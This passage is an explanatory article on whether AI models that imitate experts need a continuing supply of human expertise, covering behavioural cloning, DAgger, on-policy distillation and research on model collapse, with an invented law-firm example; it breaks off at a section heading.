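# Do Models That Imitate Experts Need a Continuing Supply of Human Expertise?

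## How a model that copies experts comes to depend on them

Many artificial intelligence systems get their skill by copying people. Developers collect records of practitioners' work, such as a radiologist's report on a scan or a programmer's answer to a stranger's question. They then adjust a model until it responds to similar situations in much the same way. The result is an expert-imitating model. Once it works well, the people it copies tend to start from its draft or leave the task to it. This changes their later records, which developers would normally use to train the next model.

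Researchers disagree about how serious this is, partly because two different problems are easy to confuse. A model can get worse by learning from its own output, and people can lose the ability to notice a model's mistakes even if the model gets no worse.

### What a model learns from pairs

A model that imitates experts learns from pairs, each made up of a situation and what the expert did in it. For a contract lawyer, the situation is a clause as the other side sent it, and the response is the clause as she returned it. During training, the model produces its own response to each situation. A formula called the loss measures how far that response is from the expert's, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. In robotics and game-playing, this is called behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025)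 states the method's working assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the right action for each situation.

Both parts of that assumption can fail. If the expert made a mistake, the loss rewards the model for repeating it, and nothing in the pair marks it as a mistake. The pair also omits the expert's reason. A lawyer may strike out a clause because the law forbids it or because this client once lost money on it, and the deletion looks the same either way. Thousands of pairs can still teach a model much about what lawyers usually do, but *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) finds that cloned behaviour falls short in unfamiliar situations.

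Sometimes the expert also knew something that was not in the model's inputs. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted the clinical note and a clinician could edit it. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the software's inputs do not support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague.

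The same researchers then trained three small language models on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's file. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. It had learned from the edits that clinicians add details, so it added details that weren't in the file. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the file. Another language model simulated the edits using summaries that clinicians had written, so the size of the effect in a working hospital is uncertain.

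### An invented example: three rounds of contract review

Contract work suits this kind of training. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawyers rarely draft from scratch; they find an earlier clause and revise it. The example here is an invented law firm that reviews cloud-computing contracts for business customers.

In the first round, the firm trains a model on clauses that its lawyers marked up by hand during 2024. Many concern the fee a customer pays to move to another provider. As the law firm Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts* explains, the EU's Data Act has limited that fee to the provider's direct costs since January 2024. The lawyers wrote that limit into every contract, so the model learns to do the same. It also learns to accept a faulty clause on lost data that the lawyers have let through for years. The clause refers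 to the wrong schedule and leaves the customer without a remedy, but nobody has noticed because no client has lost any data yet.

In the second round, the lawyers open each contract with the model's revisions already in place. They change some revisions and accept the rest. The firm saves the resulting contracts under the lawyers' names and trains a second model on these contracts.

The human share of a machine-drafted record can be small, but it varies widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 machine-drafted clinic notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%, so some physicians may largely rewrite their notes while others keep almost all of the machine's text.

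What a model learns from an untouched draft depends on the training method. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) calls such a draft an "empty edit" and describes several ways to learn from edits. If developers train the model to reproduce the final text, an empty edit trains it to repeat its own draft. If they train it to prefer the edited version to the draft, it learns nothing from an empty edit because the two versions are identical. If they penalize it for the amount of editing, an empty edit receives no penalty. Under all of these methods, an untouched draft has the same effect whether a lawyer agreed with it or never read it.

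Misra and colleagues reasonably argue that edits can still be trusted because users need the text for their own purposes and so have a stake in getting it right. But their mathematical analysis also assumes that the user has some chance of producing the best possible answer, whatever draft they receive. That assumption is easy to accept for lawyers who learned by doing the work themselves.

This is harder to grant in the third round, when the drafts are good enough that a partner approves them in batches, mostly unread. The senior lawyers have retired, and the newer ones have never marked up a cloud contract unaided. The firm trains a third model on the year's output, nearly all of which the second model wrote.

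From 12 January 2027, Article 29 of the Data Act bars providers from charging customers to switch, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The model keeps writing in the old limit on switching fees because every example it has seen did so. Deleting the fee everywhere would also be wrong, because Travers Smith notes that providers may still charge, at cost, for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses in parallel. That spring a client loses its data, and the clause with the wrong schedule matters for the first time.

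The firm has by then handled four kinds of training data:

- fresh expert data: new records of what people do when no model influences them, in the world as it now is. The firm had these in the first round. It could have them again if a lawyer marked up this month's contracts with the model switched off.
- archived expert data: human records from an earlier period. The mark-ups of 2024 remain genuine, but they do not follow later changes in the law.
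- model-influenced data: records of work that a person did with a model's draft, suggestion or alert in view. The second round consists of these.
- synthetic data: training data that a model produced. Most of the third round belongs here, although the firm's files still name a lawyer as the author.

Synthetic data can be useful when its makers know which data is synthetic and have real data to test it against. Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) built a contract-revision system with the New York utility Con Edison, described in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They wanted the full history of each clause, with the reasons for every change, but could not get it. They had 430 labelled revisions, many of them labelled by a rule of thumb that counted a clause as unacceptable if negotiators had edited it and acceptable if it departed from the template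 but drew no edit. A language model used these to generate about 27,000 more. A classifier trained on the synthetic revisions correctly labelled 84.7% of the real ones. The invented firm could not run such a test on its third-round data because it can no longer tell which records came from humans.

### Degradation and loss of correction

Degradation means the model gets worse because it learns from its own output. Each round of training uses only a finite sample of what the previous model could write, so rare cases drop out by chance, and mistakes from one round become examples for the next. A clause that appeared in three contracts out of ten thousand may vanish from the model's drafts. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse.

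Loss of correction is a failure among the people around the model. It happens when the world changes or an old error surfaces, and nobody competent is left to point it out. If the firm had frozen its first model and never retrained it, that model could not have degraded, but it would still have got the moving fee wrong after January 2027 and passed the clause with the wrong schedule.

A small piece of mathematics helps to separate a model that has forgotten from one that is out of date. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, follows a single item of knowledge through repeated rounds of training. Fresh data supply the item with probability φ. If they do not, the previous model's output passes it on with probability σ, provided the previous model held it. The item stops being true with probability u in each round. If q is the share of such items that the model holds correctly,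 then

q in the next round = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q.

When φ is 0.3, q settles at about 81% whether copying loses one item in ten in an unchanging world, or copying is perfect and one fact in ten changes each round. In the unchanging world the model has lost the other 19% of items, while in the changing world, by Le's companion equation for outdated answers, it holds an old value for every one of them and will give it when asked. An accuracy score alone does not show which has happened.

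Le also tested this on a small language model and 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. In one version, every round started from the same original model and trained it on 30% fresh statements and 70% text from the previous round's model. While nobody moved, the model named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for a model trained only on fresh statements. When 40% of people moved between rounds, it named a former home for 8% of them. Another version, which kept what the model had learned in earlier rounds, was right for 65% of people while nobody moved, but gave outdated answers for 21% once people did. The test used only one fact per person, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in a law firm or a hospital.

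In Le's experiment, the fresh statements come from a program, which doesn't lose its skill as people may. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a potential loop through training, in which a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, developers count the approval as success, and the next model produces drafts that are even easier to approve. They argue for this loop but report no experiment that follows a model through it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma, that using AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

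### Reasons to expect less trouble

Old records do not disappear unless someone deletes them. In another of Le's experiments, a simple word-prediction model that trained only on its own output for twelve rounds kept about a fifth of the rare words in its training text. When each round also included all the earlier text, it lost none. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) advises developers to keep a permanent core of human data in every round, and to limit synthetic data to 10% in medical, legal and financial work.

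This is a good answer to degradation, but a firm can't apply a 10% limit if it cannot tell its synthetic records from the rest. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes that hospitals tag AI-influenced records and pause retraining when there are too many, but it lists no known production use. An archive from 2024 also contains no record of how lawyers handled a rule that took effect in 2027.

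Some work also needs very little from experts, because the result can be checked. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot system that needs a person only to sketch the phases of a task, and one video of a successful attempt is enough for the sketch. Because it is clear whether the robot reached the goal, the system's own successful runs can then serve as training data.

Parts of contract review are like this. A short program could flag every reference to a wrong schedule, and a language model with access to the statute might well find the new rule on moving fees by itself. Someone still has to devise the check and know its exceptions, but that takes far fewer experts than reading every contract.

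How reliable a check is depends partly on where it gets its information. In the Con Edison system, the classifier that scored the rewritten clauses during training also judged the final results, and it accepted up to 81.9% of them. Topollai and colleagues call this a practical proxy, and an experienced negotiator might have accepted a different share. Experts are an imperfect standard too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) uses physicians' labels as the truth but notes that physicians make calculation errors and disagree on ambiguous cases.

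### Questions to ask of any such system

- Where does the human signal come from? It matters who made the records, when, and whether a model's draft was on the screen. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors where their training labels came from.
- What replaces the signal when people stop producing it? An archive, paid experts, synthetic data and an automatic check are all possible answers, and each fails in its own way. An archive goes out of date, for instance, and a check covers only what its author thought of.
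- Who would notice an error? The answer should name a person or a test. If it is a person, it helps to know when they last did the task without the model. At the invented firm, the first to notice was a client who had lost its data.

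## A driving game in which the expert had to be asked again

In contract review, the other side decides which clause the model sees next, but in driving, what the model sees depends largely on its own steering. One mistake can therefore lead to another, and a record of good driving may contain no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model drives, and the expert labels the situations it gets into. The paper is an early formal argument for keeping the expert available after the first round of training.

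### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a person drives a kart around a track while a program records each screen image and the person's steering. The person stays near the middle. A model trained on these pairs then takes over, and at one bend it steers slightly too far left. The edge of the track is now closer than in any image the model learned from, so its next move is more likely to be wrong and may take it further left. The person could easily have steered back, but never needed to during the recording.

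To see how much harm this can do, suppose a lap has T steps, each scored for harm from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Let ε be the model's error rate, the share of steps on which it would choose differently from the expert in the situations that the expert's own driving produces.

In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake and every step from then on costs 1. A mistake on the first step costs T, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

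ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

or about half of T²ε. If all the mistakes fall on the first step, the cost can reach the full T²ε, which is the bound that Ross and colleagues give for plain copying.

For a lap of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 1,000, which is every step of the lap, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible losses. If mistakes occur independently at that rate, the expected loss is about 368 steps. On a lap of 100 steps, the same model would lose about 5, so making the lap ten times as long increases the expected loss by a factor of about 75.

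Now suppose the expert labels the situations that the model itself reaches, and training brings the error rate in those situations down to ε. Let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose also that the model drives the start of the lap and the expert drives the rest, and that we extend the model's part one step at a time. Each extra step adds to the cost only if the model disagrees with the expert there, and then by at most u. Over the whole lap, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε. If u is 5, that is 5 steps on the 1,000-step lap.

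This only helps if mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong move can ruin the rest of the lap, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 1,000. The two error rates are also measured in different situations, the expert's and the model's own, and 0.001 may be harder to reach in the model's because they are more varied. DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on how well the chosen type of model can fit the expert's answers across all the situations the model gets into. It also assumes a loss function of a suitable shape and enough rounds of labelling, with the number needed roughly proportional to u × T.

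### What the expert did in each round

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the program stores each image with the expert's steering.
2. Developers train a model on these pairs.
3. The model drives. For each image it reaches, the expert gives the steering they would have chosen.
4. Developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new model on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the version that does best in a separate test.

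The expert can also take the controls for some steps in early rounds. This stops a poor first model from filling the dataset with positions that a better model would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. The model was very simple. Five times a second, it calculated the steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and the researchers counted falls per lap.

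Plain copying did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With an earlier method that also collected labels along the learner's path, the kart still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. By then the expert had supplied roughly 15,000 labels and could presumably have stopped, as long as the track stayed the same.

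In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The model had to copy the planner's button presses using only features of the screen. The researchers measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. A model trained only on the planner's own games often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so its games had no examples of getting free. Training on more of these games didn't help. DAgger had the planner label the positions its models reached, including those stuck against obstacles, and its models got an average of about 3,000 units into the stage.

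The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. Plain copying got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input. No expert had to provide new labels, because the dataset already contained the right letter for every position.

### When plain copying is enough

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer methods that ask the expert again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measured mistakes over a whole run instead of step by step, and showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can do much better than the bound suggests.

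Let ρ be the chance that the copy and the expert disagree at least once during a lap. Until they first disagree they follow the same path, so ρ is the same whichever of them is driving. The move from the expert's situations to the copy's, which caused the trouble before, now adds nothing. A disagreement can spoil at most all T steps of the lap, so the copy is expected to lose at most T × ρ more steps than the expert. If ρ is 0.001 and T is 1,000, the limit is one step.

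A ρ of 0.001 is a far stricter standard than an error rate of 0.001 per step, which could mean a mistake on 63% of laps. Foster and colleagues proved that longer laps need not make the stricter standard harder to reach. In their analysis, the guaranteed limit on ρ is inversely proportional to the number of recorded laps, however long each one is. If all that matters is whether the kart finishes, how much worse the model does than the expert doesn't depend on lap length either.

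The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. It also assumes that training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and penalizes a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. Finally, it assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T, and in the worst case asking the expert again doesn't help.

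In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the copy did no worse over 500 steps than over 50. It did worse at completing longer strings of brackets, which they attribute to the task itself becoming harder. The experts were neural networks, and each copy had the same design as its expert, so the first condition was guaranteed to hold.

The kart model could hardly have met that condition, because a person's steering is unlikely to be a weighted sum of 475 pixels. The Mario model had a similar problem, since its expert was a planner that used information that wasn't on the screen. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that when a model cannot match its expert, the remaining error can still grow with the length of the task. Steering is also a continuous action, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying such actions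 in unstable systems can produce errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Longer demonstrations don't prevent this.

Real experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who makes random mistakes on some fraction of steps, and a learner meant to match what the expert would do without them. In the worst case, if the expert makes mistakes on 1% of steps in a 1,000-step task, plain copying needs about 24,000 times as many demonstrations. If the expert instead labels the situations the learner itself reaches, the number needed grows at most with the square of the task's length. The proof of that limit assumes the learner knows how often the expert makes mistakes and of what kind.

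They tested this by training small language models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. The expert had a 20% chance of slipping at each word or symbol and wrote nonsense after its first slip. Models trained by plain copying learned nothing from over a million interactions with this expert, while those trained with the researchers' method of asking again reached perfect accuracy. Random slips can average out like this, but when the expert makes the same mistake every time, as with the invented law firm's faulty clause on lost data, asking again only produces the same wrong label.

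### A stronger model as the expert

Since 2025, several developers of language models have used a form of this method in which another model does the correcting. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration and compares the method to having a chess teacher grade each of a pupil's own moves. A smaller model, the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each word at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but did not penalize the final answer, because it followed from what came before.

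The method takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. According to figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a small model trained with the method scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%. Some developers now use many teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4's developers report using more than ten.

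This removes the kart expert's job of labeling the student's situations, and a teacher can grade far more text than any person could. But the teacher has to be trained too. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training each teacher on examples from one field and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. When no such check is possible, as with a lawyer's sense of which risks a client can bear, the teacher still depends on what people did or wrote.

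The student may also pick up the teacher's mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early about a fifth of the time, an error their students almost never made. In one of the two forms of the method they compared, students learned to predict what the teacher would write at each point in the students' own answers, and their error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this form is the direct equivalent of DAgger's training step, with the teacher in the expert's place.

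The other form, which recent developers use, grades the student's own words. A word that the student rarely writes gets little correction in either direction, and the error rate rose by less than 0.05 points. This method delayed the error more than it prevented it. With one pair of models, three of eight runs acquired the error within 210 steps. Students from that pair that already made the mistake in about one answer in a thousand adopted it within 42 steps. The usual test, which checks only a model's most likely answer, missed the error in those students, so Li and colleagues recommend also checking a sample of varied answers.

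A fixed teacher does protect against one kind of decline. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its own answers, the model became worse at following instructions. The lab argues that a student with a fixed teacher avoids this because the standard it learns from doesn't change. But a fixed teacher doesn't reflect later developments, just as the law firm's frozen model doesn't reflect later changes in the law.

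Another of the lab's experiments suggests that a teacher can restore a weakened skill, but new facts have to come from outside. The lab trained an assistant on a mixture of its internal documents and ordinary chat. Correct answers about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but the assistant's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original assistant to teach the newly trained one, which raised the instruction score to 83%. Correct answers about the company also rose, to 41%, although the teacher had never seen the documents. The student had learned those facts from the documents in the earlier round.

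## Language models retrained on their own text

The best-known study of language models trained repeatedly on their own output is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write an artificial replacement for that text, and trained the next model on the replacement. They continued for nine generations, and the result was model collapse. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment under different conditions, often with milder results, and they still disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory.

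### Nine generations of Wikipedia

The model was OPT-125m, which Meta had already trained on general text. Its 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) make it tiny by present standards. The researchers first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection and had it write another.

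They measured every model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text held back for testing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before it was trained on any of the Wikipedia articles and 34 afterwards.

The researchers ran the experiment under two regimes, five times each:

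- No original data kept. Each model made five passes through its training data, and later generations saw only artificial text. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model scored 34, this probably means a rise of 20 to 28 points, which fits a plot whose axis runs up to 60.
- 10% of the original data kept. Each model made ten passes, and every training set included a random tenth of the original data. The researchers describe the damage as minor, and the axis of this plot stops at 42.

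Given a passage about the builders of English parish churches, the model trained on real articles continued with a paragraph on revival architecture. That paragraph already contradicted itself, dating one church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The ninth-generation model, given the same passage, listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

A growing share of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but a few sequences also appeared that it would almost never have written. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases might explain the decline, so they penalized repetition. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

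The models generated text by beam search, which may have made the decline steeper. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations at each step (five here) instead of drawing words at random according to their probabilities, so it leaves out unusual phrasings before any new model trains on the text.

### How rare phrases and variety disappear

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error that can build up over the generations. Statistical error arises because a finite sample can miss parts of the data by chance. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts probability in the empty space between them. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best available model even with unlimited data. They consider statistical error the main source, and it is the easiest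 to work out by hand.

Suppose 1% of the clauses in a law firm's contracts contain a certain phrase, and each generation learns from 100 clauses that the previous model wrote. Suppose also that every model reproduces the frequencies in its sample perfectly. Each clause lacks the phrase with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 100 lack it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the phrase is missing from a sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain it. The chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and over 80% after ten.

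In the remaining cases the phrase has usually become more common by luck, so its average frequency over many repeats of the experiment stays at 1%. If the process runs long enough, each chain of models ends with a single phrase, which is this one in 1% of chains.

A larger sample protects this phrase, but rarer ones can still disappear. With 10,000 clauses per generation, a phrase at 1% should turn up about 100 times and has almost no chance of vanishing in one round. But a phrase that appears once in 10,000 clauses now has a 37% chance of vanishing in one round, as the first phrase did with the smaller sample. A rare diagnosis in a hospital's reports can be lost in the same way. Real language models never give any phrase a probability of exactly zero, so their losses are less final.

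Quantities lose variety too. Imagine that the firm's contracts allow different numbers of days for payment, spread in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation fits a new curve to 100 numbers drawn from the last one. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable, and its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies a little closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. It misses the true mean by σ²/100 in average squared distance, and the estimate comes out too low by the same amount:

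expected new variance = σ² − σ²/100 = 0.99 × σ².

After 100 generations the curve keeps on average 37% of its variance, and after 500 less than 1%.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which makes the estimate right on average. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected estimate and still proved that the variance shrinks to zero with certainty, because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original amount. With samples of 100, a typical chain of models still loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while the variance of a few chains grows enough to keep the average from falling.

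### Photographs of faces, kept or renewed

The tenth of the data that Shumailov and colleagues kept came from the original articles, so their experiment did not test whether new human data would work better than old. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in image models. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.

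The researchers trained a model on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each later generation from scratch on 70,000 images generated by the previous one. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces became stronger with each generation, and by the fifth, the quality and variety of the faces had clearly fallen. When the researchers kept all the original photographs in the training set and added generated images, the same faults appeared more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real data delays the decline but does not prevent it.

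In simulations with Gaussians and with a model of handwritten digits, results were better when each generation received new real examples along with the previous model's output. The error settled at a level that depended on how much real and synthetic data each round contained. The quality of the first model did not affect that level.

Small amounts of synthetic data helped, because they carried information from real examples that earlier generations of the model had seen. In the Gaussian simulations, too much synthetic data made the model worse than one trained on the new real data alone. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data was high when real data were scarce and fell as real data became more plentiful.

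Alemohammad and colleagues also looked at selection. People who generate images usually keep the attractive ones, and many programs have a setting that does this automatically. In the experiments, such selection preserved quality but made variety disappear faster, and it lowered the amount of synthetic data that a model could tolerate. (Selection by a check that knows the right answer, as in Go, is a different matter.)

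### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Shumailov and colleagues had only fine-tuned a language model already trained on a good deal of English text. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) called for studies of models trained from scratch. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues ran such a study and compared two ways of handling the old data. In one arm, each generation's text replaced all earlier data, while in the other it was added to the original text and the output of all earlier generations.

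One experiment used small models and TinyStories, a collection of stories at kindergarten reading level. For the smallest model, the reported losses correspond to a perplexity of about 6 in the first generation. When each generation's text replaced the previous training text, perplexity rose to 11 by the fourth generation and 18 by the tenth. When each generation's text was added to the earlier text instead, perplexity was slightly below 6 in the fourth generation.

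Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, which might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers let the replacement text grow to the same size as the accumulated text. Perplexity still rose to about 9 by the fourth generation, so the amount of text explained only part of the difference.

They also repeated the experiment with the models generating text at a lower temperature, which favours probable words. Perplexity reached about 340 in the fourth generation and 19,000 in the tenth with replacement, but stayed near 6 with accumulation. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline in the *Nature* experiment, although the models and texts were different.

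Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image model. Its error on photographs of faces still rose slowly over the generations, and glasses and other accessories stopped appearing in the faces it generated. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

To see why accumulation helps, Gerstgrasser and colleagues turned to linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples with d inputs each and random noise of variance σ² in the answers. It then labels the same inputs for the next generation, with new noise of the same size. The first model's expected error is

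c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each generation replaces the last, it passes on all the errors it inherited and adds its own, so the error after n generations is n × c. If the data accumulate, the labels added in generation i make up only 1/i of the training set. Their noise moves the weights by 1/i as much, and the squared error they add is 1/i² as large. The total is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

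which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. An intermediate case, which Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out to the researchers, uses only the latest model's output but more of it each time. Its error grows with the logarithm of n. In multiples of the first model's error, the results are:

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
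| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that accumulating data also keeps the bell curve stable, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. By their formula, if each generation adds 100 samples and the curve is refitted to all the data so far, it keeps about 98.4% of its variance however many generations follow.

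### Eight meanings of collapse

An error 64% above the first model's is a clear loss, but it doesn't keep growing. Whether it counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use:

- error on real data rises catastrophically, though authors often don't say how much that is;
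- error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- error grows without limit over the generations;
- variance shrinks towards zero;
- extra training data no longer improves the model at the usual rate;
- distinct kinds of real data disappear or blur together;
- rare real cases disappear;
- the model starts to produce things that real data would never contain.

Alemohammad and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same plot because they defined collapse differently. The plot showed the error of the face generator that kept its original photographs while synthetic images accumulated. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth, so they took the plot as evidence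 that accumulation avoids collapse. A developer choosing a model would want to know how much the error increased, which a yes or no about collapse leaves out.

Schaeffer and colleagues also find several definitions of collapse in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. The *Nature* paper defines early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as convergence to something very unlike the original, often with much less variance. It also proves that, for Gaussians, the distance from the original grows without limit. The narrowing of the curve can add only a limited amount to that distance. The rest comes from the mean, which shifts a little with every new sample. With samples of 100 and the corrected variance, the mean's expected squared drift after 100 generations equals the original variance, σ², so the mean has typically moved by about one original standard deviation.

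The result then depends heavily on the choice of estimator. With maximum likelihood, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so the steps of the mean get smaller and its expected squared drift never exceeds σ². The total distance also stays bounded. The chain eventually produces the same number every time, which makes it useless, but it has not collapsed under the definition that requires unlimited error.

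The Wikipedia experiment can also be interpreted in more than one way. In an earlier version of its results, perplexity rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this isn't collapse if that means unlimited error or the loss of rare cases. It does meet the last definition on the list, because later models wrote things the first would never have written.

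They also estimate how long collapse would take. In the simple phrase-counting model, the expected number of generations until only one phrase is left is proportional to the sample size. For two equally common phrases and samples of 100, it is about 140 generations. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. They expect average error to stay under control as long as developers keep adding to their data, but they also expect rare cases to disappear. They can't say how many or how quickly.

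This persuasively answers the fear that the web will make all future language models useless, but it is less reassuring for a model that imitates experts in a narrow field. Experts are often needed for unusual cases, and the phrase that started at 1% had a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, long before total collapse. A firm's archive also holds perhaps only thousands of records on a subject, so its samples are small.

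Schaeffer and colleagues object that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. But a firm may well come close to replacing its old training data. The law firm in the invented example trained its third model only on the latest year's contracts, and a firm whose field of law keeps changing has a good reason to leave out old ones.

### A fixed amount of training

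A practical drawback of accumulation is that each generation trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data is kept but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. If every generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, real examples make up only a tenth of the tenth model's sample.

They tried this in five settings, from Gaussians to small language models trained on children's stories. The error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, although Schaeffer and colleagues note that no one had proved that it must.

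In a second experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B model on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers to instructions. Considered separately, the number of real examples accounted for 59% of the variation in error and their share for 34%. Both effects were statistically significant.

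Adding roughly 1,000 synthetic examples improved the model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but adding synthetic examples to a larger real set nearly always made it worse. A purely real set could produce a better model than a mixed set with ten times as many real examples. Removing synthetic records may therefore help more than collecting new human ones, provided someone can still tell them apart.

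### When a small share of synthetic data does harm

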